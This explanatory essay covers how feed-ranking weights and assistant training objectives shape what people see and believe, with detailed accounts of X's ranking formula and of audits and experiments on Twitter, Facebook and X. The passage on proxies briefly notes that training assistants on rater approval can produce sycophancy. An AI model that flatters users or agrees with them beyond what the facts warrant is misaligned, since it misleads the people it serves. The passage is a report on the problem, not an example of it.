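# How the objectives of recommendation and assistant systems shape belief, autonomy and democratic self-government

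## What is an AI system's objective, and how does it decide what people see?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the videos a site suggests next. An assistant is a conversational AI system, like ChatGPT or Claude, that runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce more text. The objective of either kind of system is the quantity its makers train or tune it to increase. A feed's objective is usually a blend of engagement measures, which are records of user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. An assistant's objective is mostly a score for how highly a person, or another program, would rate an answer.

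Companies can't easily measure whether a post left its reader better informed, or whether the reader would be glad a week later to have seen it. They instead optimise a proxy, something related that is easier to measure. The effect on people's beliefs depends a good deal on what the proxy is and how the system uses it.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest large platform to study because it published part of its ranking code in 2023 and has been publishing a rewritten version since January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the new version uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) adapted from Grok-1, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. X (2026) describes the system's steps in the accompanying documentation.

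When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. Others come from accounts the person doesn't follow. To find these, the system turns the person's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post on the platform, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of an AI, reports a total of a few thousand candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and anything from accounts the person has blocked or muted.

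Next comes prediction. For each remaining post, the transformer takes the record of what this person has liked, replied to and shared, and estimates the probability that the person will do each of a list of things with this post: like it, reply, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, but also mute, block or report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

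Then it sorts the posts by score and, according to JOPR, keeps about fifty. It shows 35 of them after a final check removes spam, gore and similar content.

The transformer is trained only to predict behaviour accurately, and its training does not favour replying over scrolling past. People at the company set the weights that make some predicted behaviours count more than others. If they chose different weights, the same predictions would give the same person a different feed.

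### A worked example

The weights that Twitter published in 2023 are out of date, but they show how a ranking score is calculated. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party guide to that code, lists weights for fifteen predicted actions, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A given probability of a reply therefore adds 27 times as much to a post's score as the same probability of a like.

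| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185 |
| Post B | 3% | 5% | 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.69 |

Post B ranks first by a wide margin, although the viewer is more than three times as likely to like post A. Post B might be a good question that people enjoy answering or a false claim that they feel they have to correct. The sum gives a reply the same weight in either case.

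The weights changed even within 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported an earlier version of the same file, in which a reply was worth 27 reposts and a like was worth half a repost. X released the weights used in its new system on 13 August 2026. On the same day, Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see*, reported that the company was opening up more of its ranking code. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, listed the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. Under those weights post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.265, so B still ranks higher. The order of these two posts would reverse only if a reply counted for less than 1.75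 times as much as a like.

The weights for unwelcome reactions are negative and much larger: −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction the next day. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react that way, not by the number of people who already have. Antipov explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it would never affect the ranking without a huge weight. If the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report on post B, which is high, the post would lose 0.234 points and drop to 0.031, below post A.

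The system makes several adjustments after calculating the sum. JOPR found that posts from strangers keep only 75% of their score, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and one post from a little-known author can be moved up to around fifteenth place. Another step spreads similar posts apart. These are modest editorial decisions made outside the engagement formula.

The weights have changed again since August. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026 by someone who goes through each release, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, the fourth increase in that penalty in under four months. These figures are one person's reading and warrant some caution. There is better support for a shift toward reading time. Musk said in October that X was building models to predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes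 X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). In the August code, each second of predicted viewing added 0.004 points, so two minutes of reading counted for about as much as one like predicted with certainty.

*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that data matters much more than code. Two models that learn from the same data by different methods will behave more alike than two that learn from different data by the same method. X's August 2026 release includes training code but only synthetic data, so outsiders can see what X rewards but cannot work out what a given person's feed will contain. Other large platforms use the same broad design with different actions and weights. Video services, for example, give heavy weight to viewing time. Most of these platforms disclose far less than X.

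### How developers make an assistant

Developers begin building an assistant with pre-training, in which a neural network repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast collection of books, web pages and code. Each wrong guess leads to a small correction of the network's internal numbers. The objective at this stage is to predict the likely continuation, which can be a widespread mistake. The resulting network contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use in conversation. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

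The developers then train it to answer. They usually begin with written examples of good replies. Next, human raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. People can't rate every practice answer, so the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer raters would pick. In further training, the assistant produces answers and the preference model scores them. The score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

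Reward no longer comes only from raters' choices. Developers also write rules for how the assistant should behave, such as when to refuse and how to treat contested politics, and have a language model judge practice answers against them. Automatic graders check mathematics answers against known solutions and run tests on software. For essays or medical advice, the grader may be another language model with a marking scheme, so the reward again depends on whose judgement the scheme reflects.

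An assistant's objective is harder to inspect than a feed's. A platform can change the weight its feed gives to likes or replies in a settings file, and the next refresh will differ. An assistant has no such list of weights. Training uses several rewards together to adjust billions of internal numbers, mostly before the user types anything, and no one can tell from those numbers how much a given answer owes to raters' approval and how much to a rule. A developer can still steer the finished assistant with standing instructions, but these act on dispositions already formed in training. An assistant also composes its own messages, whereas a feed selects from what other people wrote.

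### Six objectives and who sets them

Engagement and approval are two of the quantities that a company might try to raise. Four others matter as much for belief and politics.

| Objective | Who sets it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The platform's management and ranking engineers | Logs of clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time |
| Revenue | The company's management, under pressure from investors and advertisers | Advertising income, subscriptions, purchases that follow a recommendation |
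| Approval | The assistant's developer, through its choice of raters and instructions to them | Comparisons between answers; users' thumbs up or down |
| Safety | The developer, with an eye to law, customers and reputation | Share of dangerous test requests that draw a harmful answer; share of harmless ones that the assistant refuses |
| Persuasion | Whoever deploys the system: a campaign, an advertiser, a health agency, a researcher | Change in people's stated views, against a control group |
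| Truth | A developer or platform, seldom as the main target | Agreement with answer keys, experts or fact-checkers |

Real systems combine these objectives. X's formula blends engagement with a rough measure of annoyance, and its spam and violence filters serve safety. Ranking formulas seldom include revenue as a term, because people who stay longer see more advertisements, so engagement serves as a proxy. Revenue can still affect the order of posts, though. JOPR found that X's software may reorder ordinary posts after ranking them, so that advertisements appear next to content advertisers will accept.

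Users hardly appear in the middle column. They supply clicks and ratings, and can mute an author or switch to another feed, but the company decides how much a click counts.

### Why truth is rarely the target

Recommendation systems learn from reactions such as likes rather than from checks of accuracy, largely because reactions are easier to collect. A like reaches the platform within seconds and free of charge, and there are enough likes to train a very large model. Checking a factual claim can take a competent person an afternoon, and by then most of the post's audience has already seen it. Much of what people share, such as jokes, holiday photographs, opinions and expressions of grief, is also neither true nor false.

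Disagreement is the other obstacle to ranking by truth. On many politically important questions, experts are divided or a large part of the public does not accept their judgment, so a company that ranks by truth has to decide whose judgment to use. Companies dislike that role, and many of their critics would not want them to have it. Scoring individual items for truth would also not be enough, because a feed made up entirely of accurate reports of violent crime can leave its reader with a badly wrong idea of how common violent crime is.

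Assistants are a partial exception, because developers do reward correct answers directly and on a large scale in mathematics and programming, where a machine can easily check the result. This method generally can't be used for publicly disputed questions. For a question about immigration or a drug's side effects, the reward usually comes from a human rater or a grading model, and either may score a confident, well-written wrong answer above a clumsily worded correct one.

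### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what someone wants. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once monetary authorities rely on it to control the economy. The general version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Reply counts can be a poor measure of interest even when nobody is gaming them. Suppose a post gets replies partly because it is interesting and partly because it is infuriating. In a random sample of posts, the number of replies may be a decent guide to interest. But a feed picks the few dozen posts, out of thousands, with the highest predicted response, and infuriating posts will be heavily over-represented among them. The more selective the feed is, the worse replies become as a guide to interest. This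 seems to happen on X, whose feed "mistakes outrage for interest", according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

Once authors know that replies count for a lot, some write posts only to collect them. X has responded by labelling posts that push people to reply, share or click, and it says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick, who reported this, could not confirm that the final setting needed to activate this rule was on.

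The usual fix for a flawed proxy is to choose a better one. In 2012, YouTube switched from clicks to viewing time because people were clicking on videos and then abandoning them. Viewing time is harder to fake than a click and probably a better measure of real interest. But it is no better at measuring whether a video is accurate, and people also spend time on things they later wish they had skipped. Assistants have a similar problem. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their approval can produce sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery beyond what the facts warrant.

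### Exposure, belief and preference

Public debate about these systems often conflates their effects on exposure (what the system shows a person), belief (what the person takes to be true) and preference (what the person wants or values). Each effect needs different evidence. If a feed begins to favour posts about burglary, its users see more of them, which is a change in exposure. If they come to think that burglary is rising, their beliefs have changed. If they develop a taste for such posts, or start to care more about punishment, their preferences have changed. A change in preferences caused by the system is called preference shift.

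None of these steps guarantees the next. People scroll past much of what they see and disbelieve some of what they read. They can also change their minds about burglary, for example, without wanting anything new. With an assistant, exposure depends on what the answer includes and leaves out, and a user who asked a question is probably paying closer attention than one who is scrolling.

Exposure is easier to study than belief or preference. Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a baseline, such as the same posts in chronological order, though the choice of baseline affects the result. To study belief, they have to ask people what they think. Preferably, they first assign those people at random to different feeds or assistants, because people seek out material that suits the views they already hold. Preference is the hardest to study because platforms infer what people want mainly from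 their clicks. If months of recommendations have changed someone's tastes, their clicks will reflect the new tastes, and the system will appear to be serving them well.

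## What does ranking for engagement put in front of people?

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed to "meaningful social interactions", by which it meant exchanges between people, especially friends and family, rather than passive scrolling. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* recounts that in its early years the feed had favoured posts that drew clicks, likes and comments and kept people on the site. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change gave more weight to comments, shares and emoji reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, small pages and groups of non-friends.

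The aim was reasonable, but people also comment when they are quarrelling. In the same year, according to a Wall Street Journal report, a research team inside Facebook warned that the company's "algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), which cites that report, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentions of opponents predicted sharing much more strongly than emotional language did.

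Figures on sharing can't show the effect of ranking, because people who follow combative accounts will see and share combative posts on any feed. To isolate that effect, researchers have to compare what people see on a ranked feed with what the same people would have seen without the ranking.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues made that comparison in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets, mixed in random order, and judged what each tweet's author seemed to feel, how far left or right the tweet leaned, and whether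 it expressed hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings ordinarily vary; by convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) The differences in sadness and anxiety were about half as large, and partisanship and hostility towards the other side were each higher by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. When GPT-4, a language model, labelled the same tweets, the results were similar, so the pattern doesn't depend only on how partisan readers judged the tone.

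To test whether users want angry tweets, Milli and colleagues asked participants about every tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The accounts people follow don't show this, because someone may want only an account's fiercest posts but have no way to ask for them. Across all subjects, participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones (−0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for politics the ranking seems to have held people's attention partly with tweets they would have preferred not to see. The gap is small, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

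The researchers also built a third feed from the answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This stated-preference feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

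That result weakens the case for fixing the feed by asking users, though it may partly reflect the experiment's design. The ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

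### Posts that clash with users' own values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, covers a later version of the feed and examines more broadly whether the posts it promotes express what its users care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users, matched to quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, installed a browser extension. It collected posts from their "Following" feed, which shows accounts they chose to follow, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks. Participants also stated their own values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale of 19 values, such as tradition, caring, and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human judgements then marked which of the 19 values each post expressed.

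The researchers took posts from accounts that users followed and estimated how much each value expressed in a post raised or lowered its chance of reaching the For You feed. Posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition got the largest boost. Posts about caring for others, being dependable, showing concern for all people and protecting nature were less likely to reach it.

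For each person, they then ranked the 19 values by importance to that person and by how much the feed promoted them, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They repeated the comparison with the values in the posts that people followed, liked, reposted and replied to.

| Correlation of users' stated values with | Democrats | Republicans |
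|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the For You feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What they believed it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Across the whole sample, the correlation between people's values and what the feed promoted was −0.15. This is too weak to conclude that X shows people the opposite of what they value, but a ranking that served their values should produce a clearly positive correlation, as their own choice of accounts did. In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

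Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but the ranking formula weights them far more heavily than likes, as the example of posts A and B showed. A Democrat who argues with an infuriating post may therefore receive more such posts and argue with those too.

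There is much less evidence for this loop than for the mismatch. The data on people's own reactions contain 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants, which would mean only about 65 replies. There is also a simpler explanation for the gap between the parties. The researchers appear to have compared everyone's values with the same estimates of what the feed promotes. If X promotes posts about tradition and order to all its users, the mismatch will be larger for Democrats even if no individual feed has adapted to its owner's angry replies. In an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, three of the researchers call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". In their paper, they are more careful and say that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

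Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the reply explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier responded that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts written to provoke anger. Bier said X had fixed this in July 2026 by boosting predicted replies fifteenfold when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. The August weights still counted replies much more heavily than likes, so the change affected whose posts benefit from replies more than how much replies count.

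### An experiment with likes and shares

Both audits observed a feed that someone else controlled. D'Ignazi and colleagues built their own. Their participants, all in the United States, saw ten news articles about a single event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. Each person opened one article and said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do nothing. These reactions moved articles up or down the list for later participants. An opened article gained points by this rule:

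points = (1, or 1 + η if the reader also liked or shared it) × (1 for the reader's own political group, 1 − λ for the other groups)

η (eta) is the reward for active engagement and λ (lambda) is the degree of personalisation. When both are zero, every click adds one point to a list that everyone shares. When η is 100 and λ is 1, a click followed by a share adds 101 points to the list for the reader's group (left, centre or right) and nothing to the other groups' lists.

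In a preliminary round, 432 people chose articles from randomly ordered lists. They preferred articles from their own side and were somewhat more likely to open those near the top. People with strong views liked or shared about half of what they opened, against 30 to 40% for everyone else, which gives them more influence under the engagement rule. A reader who shares half of what they open adds 51 points per click on average, while one who shares 35% adds 36. When only clicks count, both readers' clicks have equal influence.

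In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that followed one of two rules. Under the rule that rewarded engagement and personalised the list, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. On the lists for right-leaning readers, hard-right articles appeared at position 3.2 on average, compared with 7.7 on the shared click-only lists.

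A reward of 100 is large, and the experiment changed the engagement reward and personalisation at the same time. Simulations that varied them separately indicated that personalisation did more than the reward to make the two audiences diverge. Each combination of topic and rule also had only three independent lists, too few for a significant result when each list counts as one observation. Still, the experiment shows that a ranking can promote extreme material without anyone at the company favouring it, because the keenest users supply most of the signal.

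### What posters learn

These comparisons all take the available posts as given, but ranking may also change what people write. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes ranking as a "selection environment" in which people notice which of their messages spread, and the posts available to everyone, including those who use a chronological feed, gradually change. Experiments on Facebook and on X (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) had conflicting results on whether a ranked feed changes its readers' opinions, and neither would detect this effect. Clementson offers an argument and no new data, so the case depends on studies of people who post.

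*Entrepreneurs of conflict* (Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood, 2026) used a language model to find personal insults in 2.2 million public statements by members of the US Congress that sat from 2023 to early 2025. Posts with insults averaged 606 reposts, against 244 for posts debating policy, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute. The 25 most combative members also received more cable news attention than the 75 least combative combined. Yet members who insulted more did not raise more money, win by larger margins or pass more laws. The study is descriptive, so it can't establish that the insults caused the extra attention.

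The reward also comes from an unrepresentative group. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* found that, among 6,135 tweets by US senators, those that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than those that engaged with them. A separate sample of 856 adults, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025) found that people who post about politics on Facebook and X tend to have more polarised feelings about the parties. A politician who uses likes to judge public opinion is mainly hearing from these users.

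The evidence is mixed on whether politicians respond to the reward of engagement. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) classified about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 newsletters that members of Congress wrote between 2009 and 2022. It found that they grew more partisan and negative as social media use increased, though much else in American politics changed over those years. *Trapped in a Vicious Cycle of Political Negativity and Incivility* (2025) found that engagement fed further negativity only before elections. Other research, covered in PsyPost's *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds*, found instead that uncivil posts generally reduced legislators' visibility, especially at the ideological extremes.

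Ordinary users also learn from likes, and Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue in *From likes to trusts* that these users come to share attention-grabbing posts even when the posts are inaccurate. But users would learn the same habit from likes and reposts on a chronological feed. Ranking presumably strengthens the effect by giving popular posts a larger audience, though none of these studies measures by how much.

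### Is the result a filter bubble?

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and popularised it in a 2011 book. Pariser argued that software that learns what people like shows them more and more of it, until they seldom see an opposing view and don't know what they are missing. By contrast, people make an echo chamber themselves by choosing whom to listen to.

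On X, the evidence points to nearly the opposite of the bubble of agreement that Pariser predicted. Users made a mild echo chamber by following accounts that shared their values, but the ranking then tended to favour posts that fitted those values less well. The 2023 audit found that users would have seen fewer tweets from opponents if Twitter had shown them the tweets they said they wanted. Seeing more opposing posts may not broaden people's minds, though, if the ranking picks those posts because they make people angry.

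In the value study, every post used for the main result came from an account the user had chosen to follow, so a post that clashed with the user's values didn't necessarily come from the other party. An angry post from an ally can also clash with a reader's values.

The experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues did produce something like a bubble, probably because participants could only like or share. Those actions mostly express approval, so ranking by them shows people more of their own side, whereas ranking by replies, which often express disapproval, can show people more of what they dislike. If this is right, knowing that a feed ranks for engagement isn't enough to predict whether it will isolate anyone.

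### How much do users choose for themselves?

Many researchers think that both stories overstate the software's influence. Oxford, Stanford and Microsoft researchers examined the browsing of 50,000 regular news readers in 2013 and found that search engines and social media added to political segregation, but that people mostly read news by going directly to sites they already favoured. Studies have also found little support for the fear that YouTube's recommendations drew ordinary viewers towards extremism. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tracked 1,181 people in 2020 and found that a small group accounted for most viewing of extremist channels, often arriving through subscriptions or links from other sites. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a later finding that only 0.4% of recommendations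 led to videos from extremist channels.

This is good evidence that recommendations do not commonly turn moderate viewers into extremists. It does not settle how ranking affects the ordinary political posts in an ordinary feed, where Milli and colleagues found a difference even after accounting for whom people followed. They also point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so ranking partly determines whom they follow.

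Position influences clicks in a similar way. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same ten posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of someone choosing it by about 40%. Participants rated the post as no less relevant, trustworthy or well made when it appeared lower, and few gave position as a reason for their choice.

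## Does a platform's ranking change what its users believe?

Ranking changes what people see and click. Its effect on their opinions seems to depend on whether researchers turn it on or off. In large experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, turning off the ranked feed for weeks or months left people's political attitudes much the same. The X experiment was the only one that also turned ranking on for some users, and those users moved to the right on several issues.

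### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting users. Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The researchers randomly assigned participants to their usual feed or an altered one for three months, and surveyed them before and after the election.

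In the most direct test of ranking, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed. These users spent about a fifth less time on the platform, and some moved to TikTok and YouTube, which also rank what they show. On Facebook they saw 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Yet their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one) did not change significantly.

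Another experiment, described in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from participants' feeds. This cut the amount of political news in their feeds by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result but were no less polarized.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber theory on 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook gave a lower ranking to all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell from 54% to 36% of what they saw. Posts from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%, because much of the space went to sources with no clear leaning. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers found no effect on eight measures of attitudes, including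 affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also found no effect in any of 272 subgroup tests.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, took the results as support for the view that there is little evidence the platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarization (Clegg (2023), in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*). But the experiments could detect only fast effects. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or less than 0.01 every three months. Nyhan and colleagues could not reliably detect a change smaller than 0.019. Even if Facebook's ranking had caused the entire rise, and removing it reversed the rise at the same speed, their experiment would not have detected the change.

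Other features of the design also favoured a null result. An article in Tech Policy Press pointed out that most people have settled views on things they care about, and that changing only one of their sources of information seldom shifts those views measurably. The participants' friends kept their ranked feeds, so participants with a chronological feed still read posts that others had found through the ranking or had learned to write to suit it.

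### Meta changed its ranking during the study

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The changes also affected participants who kept the ranked feed. For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was therefore compared with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual, and Guess and colleagues did not report this.

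*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect. In the period after the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources dropped by about 24%. Untrustworthy content made up 2.6% of the ranked Facebook feed and about 4.4% of the chronological one. If the ranked figure would normally have been about a third higher, at 3.4%, the chronological feed would still have contained more untrustworthy content, but 28% more rather than 69%. This calculation is only a rough indication, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods don't match exactly.

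It is harder to tell how the emergency changes affect the findings on attitudes. If they made the ranked feed milder, the experiment may have missed harm that Facebook's ordinary ranking does. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat answers part of the criticism, but readers could not have learned from it that the comparison feed had changed midway.

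The dispute also strengthened doubts about research that depends on a company's cooperation. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### The experiment on X

X lets every user choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's permission. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. About three quarters were already using the ranked feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. This created four groups, defined by the feed people started on and the feed they were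 assigned. In total, 4,965 people answered the final survey.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Share of their policy priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
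| Not positive about Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised these three opinion measures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points, respectively. The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the measure on the Trump investigations, for example, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

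To avoid singling out chance results, the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index by 0.017, also in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization.

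The Meta and X experiments agree wherever they overlap. Switching the ranking off did not change political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X, and affective polarization did not change in any of these tests. Switching the ranking on did change opinions about current issues, which is the new result. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the authors works, suggests that such opinions shift more easily than party identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. However, a feed can affect affective polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that changing how many hostile posts people saw altered it.

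### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. Some users like the posts that the ranked feed shows them from strangers, and they follow those accounts. When they later return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts because they still follow them.

There is some direct evidence for this. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially political activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept following much the same accounts.

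The table fits this account well. Three of the groups have similar opinions, and only the group that stayed off the ranked feed throughout differs. After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed had opinions similar to those of people who had used it all along, while people who left it still had opinions similar to those of people who stayed. If Facebook works the same way, the 2020 experiments could not have found an effect, since they tested only people who had already been using the ranked feed. Nyhan and colleagues raised a related possibility in 2023, warning that adding like-minded posts might increase polarization more than removing them would reduce it. They had not tested this, for ethical reasons.

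But no participant in the X experiment went from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back. The claim that the effect lasts comes from comparing two different groups. Tracking even a few dozen people through both switches would test it more directly, though a convincing test would need many more. The evidence about which accounts people followed is also limited. Only 556 of those who began on the chronological feed shared this information with the researchers, and the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% amounts to about ten people. Newly followed accounts can explain why an effect might last, but most of the initial change in opinion would have to come from the ranked feed itself.

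Another difficulty is that many people on the chronological feed had probably already used the ranked feed, which is the default, and left it. If exposure to the ranking has a lasting effect, it should already have affected them. They may have left quickly, the ranking may have changed since, or the effect may fade.

### How far to trust the result

The finding about switching on comes from 1,206 people, a quarter of the sample. The 5.5-point difference over the Trump investigations amounts to about 32 of the 580 people who switched. With so few people, a repeat of the study could easily find an effect half as large.

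These people had also chosen an unusual setting. They were slightly older than the other users, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other and got similar results, so these differences don't explain the asymmetry. They acknowledge that a difference they didn't measure might. For example, people who turn off the ranking may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it. The effect on that group would still be real, because chance decided who switched, but it might not apply to the majority who never touch the setting.

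Compliance and dropout look like smaller problems. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and among those who installed a browser extension, 89% were recorded using the assigned feed. When people ignore their assignment, the effect usually looks smaller. Around 22% dropped out, at nearly the same rate for both feeds. The researchers recalculated the results using pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropouts did not produce the effect.

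A more serious limitation is that the experiment covered one platform in one country, during a summer when prosecutors were bringing charges against a leading presidential candidate. X has since replaced its ranking system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), several academics praised the study's methods but warned against assuming that the effect would have the same direction elsewhere or last for years.

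### Where did the conservative slant come from?

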